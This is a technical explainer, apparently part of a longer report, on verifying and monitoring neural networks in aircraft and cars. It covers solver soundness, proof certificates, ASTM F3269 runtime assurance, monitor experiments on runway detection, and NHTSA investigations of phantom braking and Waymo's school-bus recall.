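Most proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but a car's computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. If a brake fires whenever this sum is below 0.5, a proof over real numbers will show that it never fires, but it will fire in the car. The order of operations also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Processors that do many additions in parallel may not do them in the same order each time.

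A solver is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a solver can be sound for a network's formula but not for the network that actually runs. They built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every solver the researchers tested.

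Nobody is likely to train such a network by accident, and rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually small. Engineers can allow for them by proving a stricter property, for example that the score stays below 0.49 when the brake fires at 0.5. They must then show separately that rounding on the car's own processor cannot change the score by as much as 0.01. A fixed order of operations helps. Fixed-point arithmetic also helps because, as Szász and colleagues note, engineers can bound its rounding error.

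Engineers can also try to verify the program code itself, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines general software verifiers for this purpose and notes that they do not scale well to large networks. A proof can therefore cover the running code of a small network, but only the mathematical formula of a large one.

Rounding has caused confusion in the competition. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke a constraint by a tiny amount, so one solver could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within C. If its output reaches A only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the solver that found it keeps its points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise solvers that claimed a proof.

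### Errors in the solver and checkable proofs

Solvers contain mistakes. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, and one each from α,β-CROWN and CORA. A new solver, Agate, had 955, partly because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out. These totals do not distinguish false proofs from false counterexamples. For a claim of non-action, the false proofs are the dangerous ones, because engineers can expose a false counterexample by running the network.

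Two developers wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant, and the organisers marked none of its answers as incorrect. Even if the 1,947 proofs it reported were independent and typical of its future use, the zero-failure bound would rule out only a rate above about one false proof in 650. The organisers can also detect a false proof only if somebody has a counterexample. In the vision-transformer benchmark, the solver ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while no other solver settled more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the questions for which they could find counterexamples, so the scores are not enough to tell whether ACT has a better method or is wrong.

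An assessor also needs to know what "proved" means for a given solver. SobolBox, for example, reports that a property holds if an extensive search finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", so they are evidence but not proofs.

Checking a large solver line by line is usually impractical. A solver can instead write out its proof as a certificate, which a much simpler program then checks. In the hand-worked example, a certificate for the upper part of the range could contain three statements that would all have to hold for a counterexample, where z is the output of the second ReLU:

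$$s = x - z, \qquad z = x - 0.2, \qquad s > 0.5$$

Combining the first two gives s = 0.2, which contradicts the third. The checker only has to do this arithmetic, repeat it for the lower part, and confirm that the two parts cover the whole range. It can do this without retracing how the solver found the contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that a contradiction of this kind exists whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

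*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes how applying this approach to the solver Marabou led to the first certified proof checker for neural-network verification. Marabou also has a built-in checker, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that it uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) avoids these errors by using exact fractions. It also shows that each contradiction needs at most d + 1 inequalities, where d is the number of variables, which keeps certificates short.

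The competition does not yet require certificates for proofs, although the organisers list this as a long-term goal. A certificate would protect against a faulty solver but not against rounding errors in the car's computer, because the proof would still be about the formula rather than the arithmetic that computer performs.

### From the network to the closed loop

A network can satisfy its property at every moment and still be part of an unsafe system. For example, an ACAS Xu network facing a head-on intruder could alternate between "strong left" and "strong right" every second. It would never output "clear of conflict", so the head-on property would hold, but the aircraft would fly almost straight at the intruder. Katz and colleagues recognised this gap and suggested combining their method with earlier work on ACAS X to verify that following the advice prevents collisions.

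A closed-loop proof covers the network together with the vehicle it controls. Let g be a model that gives the next state of the encounter from the current state x and the network's output f(x). Starting from a set X₀ of possible states, the solver calculates

$$X_{k+1} = \{\, g(x, f(x)) : x \in X_k \,\}$$

and checks that no Xₖ contains a collision. The exact sets soon become too complicated, so solvers enclose them in simpler, larger shapes, and the excess builds up. If each step makes the enclosure 10 per cent too wide, it will be almost seven times too wide after 20 steps. It may then include a collision that the real system could never reach, and the result is inconclusive.

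Engineers can avoid following the system step by step if they find a suitable function V of the state. V must be zero or less at every starting state and positive at every collision. It must also satisfy

$$V(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; V(g(x, f(x))) \le 0$$

A system that starts with V at zero or below then stays there, so it never reaches a collision. The solver has to check only a single step, but for every state with V at or below zero. Developers can train a second network to serve as V. One competition benchmark uses such networks for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three solvers settled all 12 of its questions, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. These networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, far fewer than a camera-based brake would need.

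Another method combines a neural-network solver with an interactive theorem prover, in which people build proofs that a computer checks. The solver proves a property of the network, and the theorem prover uses that property to prove something about the whole system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) links the two through a specification language called Vehicle. The link does not yet include certificates from the solver, so the theorem prover accepts the solver's result without checking it.

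All these proofs depend on the model g. If g is built on the assumption that a pilot responds within five seconds, and a real pilot takes eight, the proof does not cover that encounter. Engineers need trials with pilots to justify that assumption.

### Designs that rule out the forbidden output

Developers can sometimes design a network so that it cannot produce the forbidden output, whatever weights training gives it. For ACAS Xu, the head-on condition is defined by a range for each of five measurements. A few lines of code after the last layer could check whether all five are in range and, if so, choose only from the four permitted advisories. A reviewer could prove the property by reading those lines. This works only if the computer can recognise the condition while the system is running, which for a steel plate is the problem the network was meant to solve.

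A different design restricts the weights. If every weight that multiplies a value is zero or positive and the network uses ReLUs, raising an input can never lower the output. The highest score over a box is then at its upper corner, so one calculation replaces the search. For objects with a radar return of up to 1 and a height of up to 0.1, the toy brake that combines these inputs with weights 0.2 and 0.8 scores at most 0.28, so it never brakes for them. With weights 0.7 and 0.4, the maximum is 0.74, so it brakes for some of them. Networks do not automatically respond to higher inputs in a consistent direction. In a competition benchmark on monotonic behaviour in the ACAS Xu networks, four solvers found counterexamples to all 50 properties.

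The restriction also limits what a network can learn. A strong radar return may be a reason to brake for a tall object but not for one under a bridge. A network that can only add evidence in favour of braking cannot express this difference well.

Certified training is a less drastic approach that aims to produce networks whose behavior solvers can prove. One benchmark in the 2026 competition includes networks trained this way to sort photographs into ten classes. "Certified" accuracy is the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly and for which a solver proves that no change within the stated limit alters the result.

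| Permitted change to each pixel, out of 255 brightness levels | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

A guarantee against larger changes therefore comes with a large loss of ordinary accuracy. In an emergency brake, some of the extra errors would be failures to detect pedestrians.

### What credit regulators give

Applicants for aviation certification can already use proofs for conventional software. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets out how formal methods can meet some of DO-178C's objectives. The applicant must justify that the method is sound and state the assumptions behind each analysis. In its slides on formal methods, Collins Aerospace (2019) says they eliminate "some, but not all" testing.

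A proof of the head-on property could help show that a neural network meets that one requirement. It would not replace structural coverage, which exposes functions that no requirement mentions. A solver checks only the properties that somebody gives it, so if nobody writes a property about intruders from behind, it will not find a fault in how the network handles them.

EASA and Collins Aerospace investigated how formal methods could fit into learning assurance, and published the results in April 2023 in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*. According to EASA, the work addresses objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model, meaning that small changes should not have large effects. Collins Aerospace (2023) says that it proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for a set of key objectives, and that EASA validated this. The phrase describes a method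 that the agency expects to accept, which falls short of approving a product.

The project's example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. Collins has also given such networks to the competition, with three types of property. Small changes in the readings must not change the estimate much, worsening readings must shift it in the right direction, and readings within certain ranges must give an estimate within a certain range. Seven solvers settled all 62 questions in 2026, 17 of them by finding a counterexample. Proof is therefore practical for this application, but maintenance planning is a much easier place to start than landing an aircraft. A later EASA research project chose ACAS Xu as one of its three use cases, which will bring the methods closer to in-flight decisions.

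### Dividing the work between proof and tests

Proof is most useful when failures are rare and tests are expensive. Suppose a network gives the forbidden output only in a region that makes up one billionth of C. Three million random tests would have a 99.7 per cent chance of missing that region. A complete solver, which answers every question correctly given enough time, would find it. A proof also needs no assumptions about how often each input occurs or whether trials are independent.

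Formal verification is also easy to repeat. After retraining, the count of failure-free trials returns to zero, but engineers can run the solver again on the new weights. The competition allows just under two minutes for each ACAS Xu question, so all 186 take at most six hours.

Engineers still have to test everything the proof assumes, but they can choose a property that makes those tests easier. Suppose the ACAS Xu sensors measure an intruder's direction to within 2 degrees. If engineers prove the head-on property for a region 2 degrees wider on each side, and also widen the ranges of the other four measurements to allow for their errors, the proof covers every head-on encounter in which the errors stay within those limits. Flight tests then have to show that the sensors are this accurate, which is a much smaller task than showing that the network never gives the wrong advice.

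The condition for a camera-based emergency brake can't be divided this way, because it isn't defined by a range for each measurement. Developers still depend on track tests and recorded driving to support the claim that the brake will not act at plates in general.

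## Runtime monitors that block the action

Developers who cannot prove that a network will ignore steel plates can instead add a runtime monitor able to block or replace the network's output. They then have to show that the monitor works when the network is wrong and that withholding the action is safe.

### A simple function that overrules a complex one

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this approach to the Simplex architecture, which control engineers proposed in 1998. An advanced controller runs the system most of the time. A simpler controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, takes over if the advanced one drives the system towards danger. Safety then depends on the simpler controller and the switching logic, so the system can stay safe even if the advanced controller has undiscovered faults.

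The aviation standard ASTM F3269 turns this idea into requirements, mainly for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), uses the term "complex function" for the part that developers cannot assure by normal methods, such as a neural network. Four assured components surround it:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data. It discards impossible values and compares related measurements for consistency.
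2. A safety monitor compares the complex function's output, or the behaviour of the whole aircraft, with a trigger threshold.
3. When the threshold is crossed, a switch stops passing on the complex function's output.
4. A recovery function supplies a safe output instead, using only data that the input manager has checked.

The monitor may return control to the complex function once it behaves acceptably again. Under the standard, designers should avoid frequent switching and must prevent harmful jolts when the source of the output changes.

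One example is a system on US Air Force F-16 fighters that prevents crashes into the ground. The pilot flies until impact is imminent, then an autopilot steers the aircraft away from the ground and hands back control. The unassured function here is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

This design protects an aircraft only where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. ASTM defines the coverage as

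$$D_{RTA} = \Bigl(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Bigr) \cap \Bigl(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Bigr)$$

Here $D_{RF_i}$ is the set of operating points at which recovery function i can keep the aircraft safe, and $D_{M_j}$ is the set at which monitor j can detect misbehaviour. If the only monitor needs daylight, the coverage excludes night flights, even if the recovery function works in the dark. The developers must then add a monitor that works at night or prohibit night flights.

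### Boeing's taxiing demonstration

Boeing's experimental taxiing system uses a neural network, TaxiNet, to estimate from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. For safe operation, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) requires the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the centre line with a heading error of no more than 35 degrees.

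A monitor has to act well before the aircraft reaches the 8 m limit, because the aircraft keeps drifting until it stops. Suppose its heading is 10 degrees off, the monitor takes half a second to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 2 m/s²:

| Speed | Sideways drift before braking | Sideways drift during braking | Distance from the centre line at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|---|---|
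| 10 m/s | 0.9 m | 4.3 m | 2.8 m |
| 5 m/s | 0.4 m | 1.1 m | 6.5 m |

At 10 m/s, the monitor has to stop the aircraft after a fairly small deviation that the network might have corrected by itself. At 5 m/s, it can wait much longer before stopping the aircraft.

Collins Aerospace used this effect in a demonstration for a US defence research programme, which Collins Aerospace ran on Boeing's taxiing platform. The decision logic can command normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate and avoids unnecessary stops on the runway, which are a hazard in themselves. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's position without using the network:

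| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity over time | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate; also to correct the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration over time | When the other two are unavailable |

The order reflects how quickly errors grow. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s shifts the estimated position by 3 m after a minute, while a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² shifts it by 18 m. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps the system decide when to resume after slowing or stopping. The engineers used formal specifications to generate the software that selects a monitor and issues commands, and this software comes with a proof that it is correct.

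To test the design, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images before a run at 16:00 and only afternoon images before a run at noon. According to Collins Aerospace, the monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. The company gives no rate of missed or needless interventions, so the demonstration shows only that the design can work.

These monitors measure the aircraft's position, so they can catch an error without recognising its cause, whether that is afternoon light or something nobody listed. They can do this because GPS provides a second measurement of position, accurate enough to keep the aircraft on the runway even if the network follows the centre line more precisely. An emergency brake has no second measurement that shows whether the object ahead is a steel plate.

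Păsăreanu and colleagues put a different guard on TaxiNet, one that checks whether the network's response to each image satisfies rules extracted from the network beforehand. In their test on 11,108 images, the network placed the heading error in the correct one of three bands only 70 per cent of the time, and 82.1 per cent of the images passed the guard's check. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row.

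If successive checks are independent, as the researchers' model assumes, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.6 per cent and the probability of five is 0.02 per cent. But a shadow across the taxiway can affect many consecutive images, so the checks may not be independent. If successive checks always gave the same result, the system would abort about 18 per cent of the time, however many images it took.

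### What three kinds of monitor caught

Dario and colleagues classify monitors by what they look for:

- An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for.
- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor looks for inputs unlike the data on which the model was trained.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs, in the network's internal values or its output, that this particular network is making an error.

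Traffic signs show why a system may need all three. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives three examples. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how the developers set up the training. An input check is unlikely to reveal this problem, because the sign looks like the training data.

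Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on runway detection. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all from inside the approach cone, and validated it on 1,458 images of five other runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 more runways, including some images from outside the cone.

| Monitor | When it accepts an image |
|---|---|
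| ODD | The aircraft's recorded position and attitude are inside the approach cone |
| OOD | Brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of irregular detail) and the amount of edges are all within the range that is normal for the training images |
| OMS | Values from the network's last layer fall inside boxes drawn around the values that accompanied correct detections in training |

The network found 78.1 per cent of the runways, and 86.9 per cent of its detections were correct. The researchers count an image as an error if it contains a missed runway or a false detection. They report that 20.2 per cent of images are errors, although the missed runways alone imply at least 21.9 per cent. The next three columns of the table show their metrics (safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost) as shares of all images. The last column is derived from these three.

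| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
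| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the three monitors caught 48 per cent of the errors, but they also rejected 41 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors, so the images the monitors accepted were only slightly more reliable than the full set. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the gains from the individual monitors nearly add up, which suggests that the monitors complement each other. They nevertheless conclude that such monitors reject too many correct results for safety-critical use.

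A second experiment added fog, noise, extra brightness or one of two kinds of blur to the test images, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. The OOD monitor rejected 40 per cent of the images in light fog, 79 per cent in medium fog and 95 per cent in heavy fog. The network had handled most of the rejected images correctly, but rejecting them all is the right result if the claim is that the system will not report a runway in fog. However, the monitor let through the other 60 per cent of the images in light fog and rejected 19 per cent of the unaltered images.

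The OMS monitor did much worse with heavy noise, which caused errors in 82 per cent of the images. It caught only 6 per cent of those errors but rejected 46 per cent of the correct results. A probable reason is that it examines only the boxes that the network draws. If noise hides a runway completely, the network draws no box and the monitor has nothing to examine. The OOD monitor, which examines the image itself, rejected every image with heavy noise, but it caught only 16 per cent of the errors in images with medium "frosted" blur.

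Neither experiment separates missed runways from false detections. A claim that the component will not act concerns only the false detections, and the monitors may catch those at a higher or lower rate than the combined figures show.

### How detectors recognise an unfamiliar input

The OOD monitor in this experiment measures four simple properties of an image. Researchers have developed many detectors that are more elaborate, most of which use the network's confidence, the distance from familiar examples, or the error in reconstructing the input. Dario and colleagues would class any detector that uses the network's own features or output as an OMS monitor, although researchers often call it an OOD detector.

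A confidence-based detector rejects an input if the network is unsure. A classifier produces a score $z_k$ for each class k, and the usual measure of confidence is

$$c = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the softmax confidence is 88 per cent. With scores of 10 and 0, it is 99.995 per cent. An unfamiliar input should bring the scores closer together, but it can also push them apart and raise the confidence, because the formula does not account for whether the network has ever received a similar input.

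A distance-based detector compares the network's internal features z with those of the training data, which have mean μ and covariance Σ. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely each feature normally varies:

$$d = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

This works only if the features preserve the relevant differences between inputs. The toy brake, with weights 0.7 and 0.4, gives a score of 0.7 to both a steel plate and a car with a radar return of 0.5 and a height of 0.875. A detector that uses only the score cannot distinguish them, but one that uses the original measurements could easily detect that the plate is unlike any car.

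Reconstruction-based detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. Developers train it on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK, an experimental pedestrian-braking system, uses this kind of monitor. The method can fail on simple images. For example, a uniform grey view of thick fog is easy to rebuild even if the training data contained no fog.

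Developers can also train the main network to estimate its own error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) reports a landing network whose uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, which means its errors are about as large as it predicts. A large estimate can then indicate a fault. But good calibration, like a low average error rate, can hide poor results on a rare kind of image.

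Hodge and colleagues review detectors of unfamiliar inputs as a source of evidence for safety cases. They find that detectors are useful during development as well as in operation, because they can reveal gaps in the data before release. They list several causes of unfamiliar inputs, including blurred cameras, more fog than the designers expected, and training data that lack scenes too dangerous or expensive to record. Detection is hardest in the last case, because developers have few examples for testing the detector.

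Out-of-distribution detection is also not learnable in general, which means that without further assumptions, no method can be sure of approaching the best possible detector just by using more training data. Suppose 5 per cent of ordinary road images are grey and low in contrast. If every unfamiliar image the car will meet is also grey, a good detector should reject grey images. If none are, rejecting grey images only causes false alarms. The training data contain only familiar images, so they are the same in both cases. Any method will therefore produce the same detector in both, and that detector will be far from the best in at least one.

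Developers can avoid this limit by listing the unfamiliar inputs they expect, such as fog and glare, and testing the detector on examples of each. These tests provide no evidence about conditions that nobody thought to list.

### When the network and the monitor fail together

If a network acts wrongly in 1 per cent of cases under condition C and its monitor misses 1 per cent of those errors, the system acts wrongly in 0.01 per cent of cases. The miss rate must be measured on the network's own errors, because a monitor that fails in 1 per cent of *all* cases under C could fail in every case where the network acts wrongly. The system would then act wrongly in 1 per cent of cases.

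Let p(x) and m(x) be the probabilities that the network and the monitor fail in conditions x. If the two fail independently once the conditions are fixed, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[p\,m] = E[p]\,E[m] + \mathrm{Cov}(p, m)$$

The covariance is positive if the same conditions are difficult for both. For example, suppose glare affects 1 per cent of encounters with a steel plate, and the network and the monitor each fail in 1 per cent of encounters overall:

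| Chance that each one fails in glare | Chance that both fail, over all encounters | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | Same |
| 10% | 0.018% | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 0.25% | 25 times |
| 90% | 0.81% | 81 times |

The average failure rates are identical in every row, so tests that measure the network and the monitor separately could not reveal the difference.

A shared camera can cause this problem, and so can shared training data, even if the cameras are separate. If neither the network nor a learned plate detector saw a plate with a raised edge in training, both may mistake one for a car. Using different sensors, such as the GPS and camera on the taxiing aircraft, reduces the risk. The computer-vision monitor in that demonstration gives less protection when the camera is at fault, because it also relies on images of the runway.

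To measure the monitor's miss rate, developers need enough errors by the network. By the zero-failure calculation, a monitor that catches 299 errors without a miss has a miss rate below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the network errs in 1 per cent of cases, developers need about 29,900 trials to collect that many errors. They would need almost the same number to show directly that the whole system's failure rate is below 0.01 per cent. The monitor makes the system safer but does not by itself reduce the testing needed to demonstrate this.

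Developers can collect errors faster by searching for them in simulation or by selecting difficult scenes from recordings. The miss rate then applies only to those errors, which may be easier or harder to detect than the ones that occur in use. In the runway experiment, the three monitors together missed 52 per cent of the network's errors on unaltered images.

### When withholding the action causes harm

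ASTM advises designers to define an acceptable false-alarm rate. For an emergency brake, a false alarm can be serious because the monitor blocks braking that the car needs. If each car in the fleet of a million that would brake needlessly 300,000 times a year needs its emergency brake once in ten years, the fleet has 100,000 necessary activations a year. A monitor that blocks 99 per cent of the needless activations prevents 297,000 of them a year. If it also blocks 1 per cent of the necessary ones, it causes 1,000 missed activations a year. The monitor then improves safety only if a missed activation does less than 297 times as much harm, on average, as a needless one.

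The car may need to brake even when the condition in the claim is true. Road workers sometimes stand on or near steel plates, and a monitor that blocks braking whenever it recognises a plate would also block braking for the worker. The monitor should therefore block braking only if the plate is the sole reason for it, which is much harder to determine than whether a plate is present.

Checking also takes time. Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h can stop just short of an obstacle by braking at 9 m/s². If a monitor delays the braking by 0.3 seconds, the car hits the obstacle at about 39 km/h. Developers can start with gentle braking and allow full braking only when the monitor agrees, which reduces the harm from both kinds of error. For aircraft, ASTM requires the designer to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

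During a landing, the safe response to a rejected detector output changes as the aircraft nears the runway. The approach cone for the runway detector begins 3 nautical miles out and ends about 150 m from the runway. An aircraft at 70 m/s flies through it in about 77 seconds. If a monitor rejects the detector's output early in the cone, the aircraft can abandon the landing and climb away. At the end of the cone, the aircraft is about two seconds from the runway and may touch down before it can climb. It may then be safer to continue briefly using the last good position and inertial measurements.

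ASTM allows for several recovery functions, with a priority scheme that could, for example, choose the lowest-risk one. To use such a scheme here, the developers would have to show that each function works in its part of the approach and that together they cover the whole approach. Take-off poses a similar difficulty because above a certain speed the aircraft can no longer stop on the remaining runway. Collins Aerospace listed decisions about both landing and take-off as problems for later work.

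### Evidence for the monitor

If safety depends on the monitor, the monitor has to meet the standard that the network could not. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the complex function would need development assurance level A, the monitor, the switch and the other components that constrain it need level A too. If the monitor is a few lines of conventional code, such as "halt if the aircraft will stop more than 8 m from the centre line", developers can follow DO-178C. They also need evidence that the GPS error is small enough and that the brakes work as assumed.

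This kind of monitor also makes the network easier to update. ASTM lists upgrades after certification among the benefits of its design, since the monitor limits the aircraft's behaviour whatever the network does. This benefit largely disappears if the safety argument depends on the fraction of the network's errors that the monitor catches. Retraining changes which errors the network makes, so developers must measure that fraction again.

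Collins Aerospace raised the more basic question of whether engineers can build a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the network. They can if the unsafe outcome is a position, a speed or an excessive deceleration, but usually not if the monitor has to recognise something in an image, because that is the task the developers needed a network for. A second network that recognises steel plates needs representative data, tests under the right conditions and a measured error rate, just like the network it monitors.

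Even a monitor that checks weather and light can have this problem if developers learn its limits from data. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes such a monitor for automated valet parking, where an object detector triggers the emergency brake. The monitor combines measurements of light, fog, rain and speed into a confidence score for the detector. An algorithm refined the limits of the operating domain using simulated drives.

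Some of the resulting rules make little physical sense. One rule, which applies above about 57 km/h in heavy rain, places the car inside its operating domain if the fog value is 2,615 or less and outside it if the value is higher. The paper measures fog as visibility in metres, so the rule permits driving when visibility is worse and forbids it when visibility is better. The rules are short enough for a reviewer to notice this, but if a neural network contained the same mistake, no one could find it by reading the network.

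A learned monitor can still be useful if developers claim only a modest benefit from it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most 10 per cent of the network's errors, they need to test it on 29 errors, and it must catch them all. If the network errs in 1 per cent of cases, that takes about 2,900 trials. If the network's error rate is already well established, the result supports a claim that the network errs and the monitor misses the error in at most about 0.1 per cent of cases. To show that the monitor misses at most one error in 1,000, they would need it to catch 2,995 errors without a miss, which would take about 300,000 trials, and they would have to repeat the measurement whenever they retrained the network or the monitor.

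## Evidence from vehicles in use

Owners drive in weather, on roads and with loads that no developer listed, and a large fleet covers more distance in a day than most test programmes cover in a year. Reports from these cars can reveal false activations that did not appear in any earlier kind of evidence, but only after the fault has reached public roads.

In each case below, the condition that should have prevented the action was missing from the developers' list, was on the list but not detected, or was detected and then mishandled. More test scenes help with the first kind of failure, a better detector with the second, and tests of the whole decision process with the third.

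### Braking with nothing ahead

Since 2022, NHTSA has investigated unexpected braking in vehicles from three manufacturers. The agency starts with a preliminary evaluation and can upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall.

| | Tesla Model 3 and Y | Honda CR-V and Accord | Honda Insight and Passport | Freightliner and Western Star trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model years | 2021–2022 | 2017–2022 | 2019–2023 | 2017–2022 |
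| Vehicles | 695,000 | About 3 million | 295,125 | About 250,000 |
| Opened | February 2022 | February 2022 | March 2024 | May 2023 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 1,294 | 106 | 32 |
| Reports to the manufacturer | 25,731 | Withheld | 412 | 345 |
| Total without duplicates | 25,900 | 2,876 | 475 | 347 |
| Reported crashes | 0 | 47 | 3 | 24 |
| Status | Closed June 2026, no recall | Upgraded April 2024 | Upgraded January 2025; no recall by December 2025 | Upgraded October 2025; still active in November 2026 |

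The Tesla case concerns adaptive cruise control and the more advanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving functions, which are separate from the emergency brake. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that, in the typical complaint, a car travelling at motorway speed with no vehicle ahead lost 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator.

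NHTSA did not establish a definite cause, but some of Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022. Complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because it found little demonstrated hazard, but it noted that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

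A clear road with shadows is an ordinary condition, so the failure is probably in detection. The track tests in the US braking standard would not have revealed it, because they cover emergency braking and include no shadows from bridges or trees. Developers could have looked for it by running the camera-only software on recordings from cars that still had radar, and examining every scene in which the camera-only version would have braked but the version with radar would not.

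Honda's emergency brake uses both radar and a camera, according to Sophia and Shah (2024), so a second sensor does not by itself prevent such complaints. The first investigation covered 1,732,000 vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight, before NHTSA added later model years. Daily Hornet's *93 Injuries Linked to Honda CR-V and Accord Phantom Braking* puts the wider group at about 3 million. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limitations, but many owners told NHTSA that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. A short test drive near the dealership is unlikely to reproduce a fault that occurs only at a particular bridge when the sun is low, so a dealer's failure to reproduce it does not show that the owner was mistaken.

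NHTSA opened the second Honda investigation over similar complaints about other models, and *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) lists it as pending. The public files for both Honda investigations describe the alleged braking but identify no cause.

The truck investigation began with only 18 complaints, by NHTSA's count. According to Trucking Dive, some drivers said the problem arose as they approached bridges and overhead signs. Both are familiar sources of radar reflections, so this again looks like a failure to recognise a listed condition. Daimler, which makes the trucks, says most false activations are very short and reduce the speed by about 8 km/h. But among the 347 reports, NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counts 24 of a crash, 13 of an injury and one of a death. These are allegations, and investigators have yet to establish that false braking caused each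 crash.

The same document reports similar failure rates for the three versions of Detroit Assurance that Daimler fitted, but far fewer claims for the same truck models with another system, Wabco OnGuard. This makes the roads or the trucks themselves a less likely explanation for the failures. NHTSA does not compare how often the systems fail to brake when they should, so OnGuard could have fewer false activations either because it is better at recognising obstacles or because it requires stronger evidence before braking. Track tests with a stopped vehicle and then an overhead sign would help to separate these explanations.

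### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. A driverless car must therefore not move past the bus while those signals are active. Robotaxis operated by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, repeatedly broke this rule.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to an interaction between two functions. An older function made the car avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the car predicted the intentions of other road users. A car would stop correctly for a school bus, classify itself as obstructing the bus, and drive off while the stop arm was still out. The older function had not caused this behaviour before it received the new predictions.

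The condition was listed, and the car stopped, which shows that it detected the condition in these cases. The planning software then mishandled it. A high detection score for stop arms would therefore not have revealed the fault. Waymo could have found it by simulating a bus that stays stopped, with its signals on, for longer than the car waits before moving. Developers need to repeat that test whenever they change any function that can influence the decision to move, even if the bus detector is unchanged.

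A rule in conventional code could also have blocked the movement whenever the detector reported an active stop arm, and engineers could have proved that the car would obey that rule.

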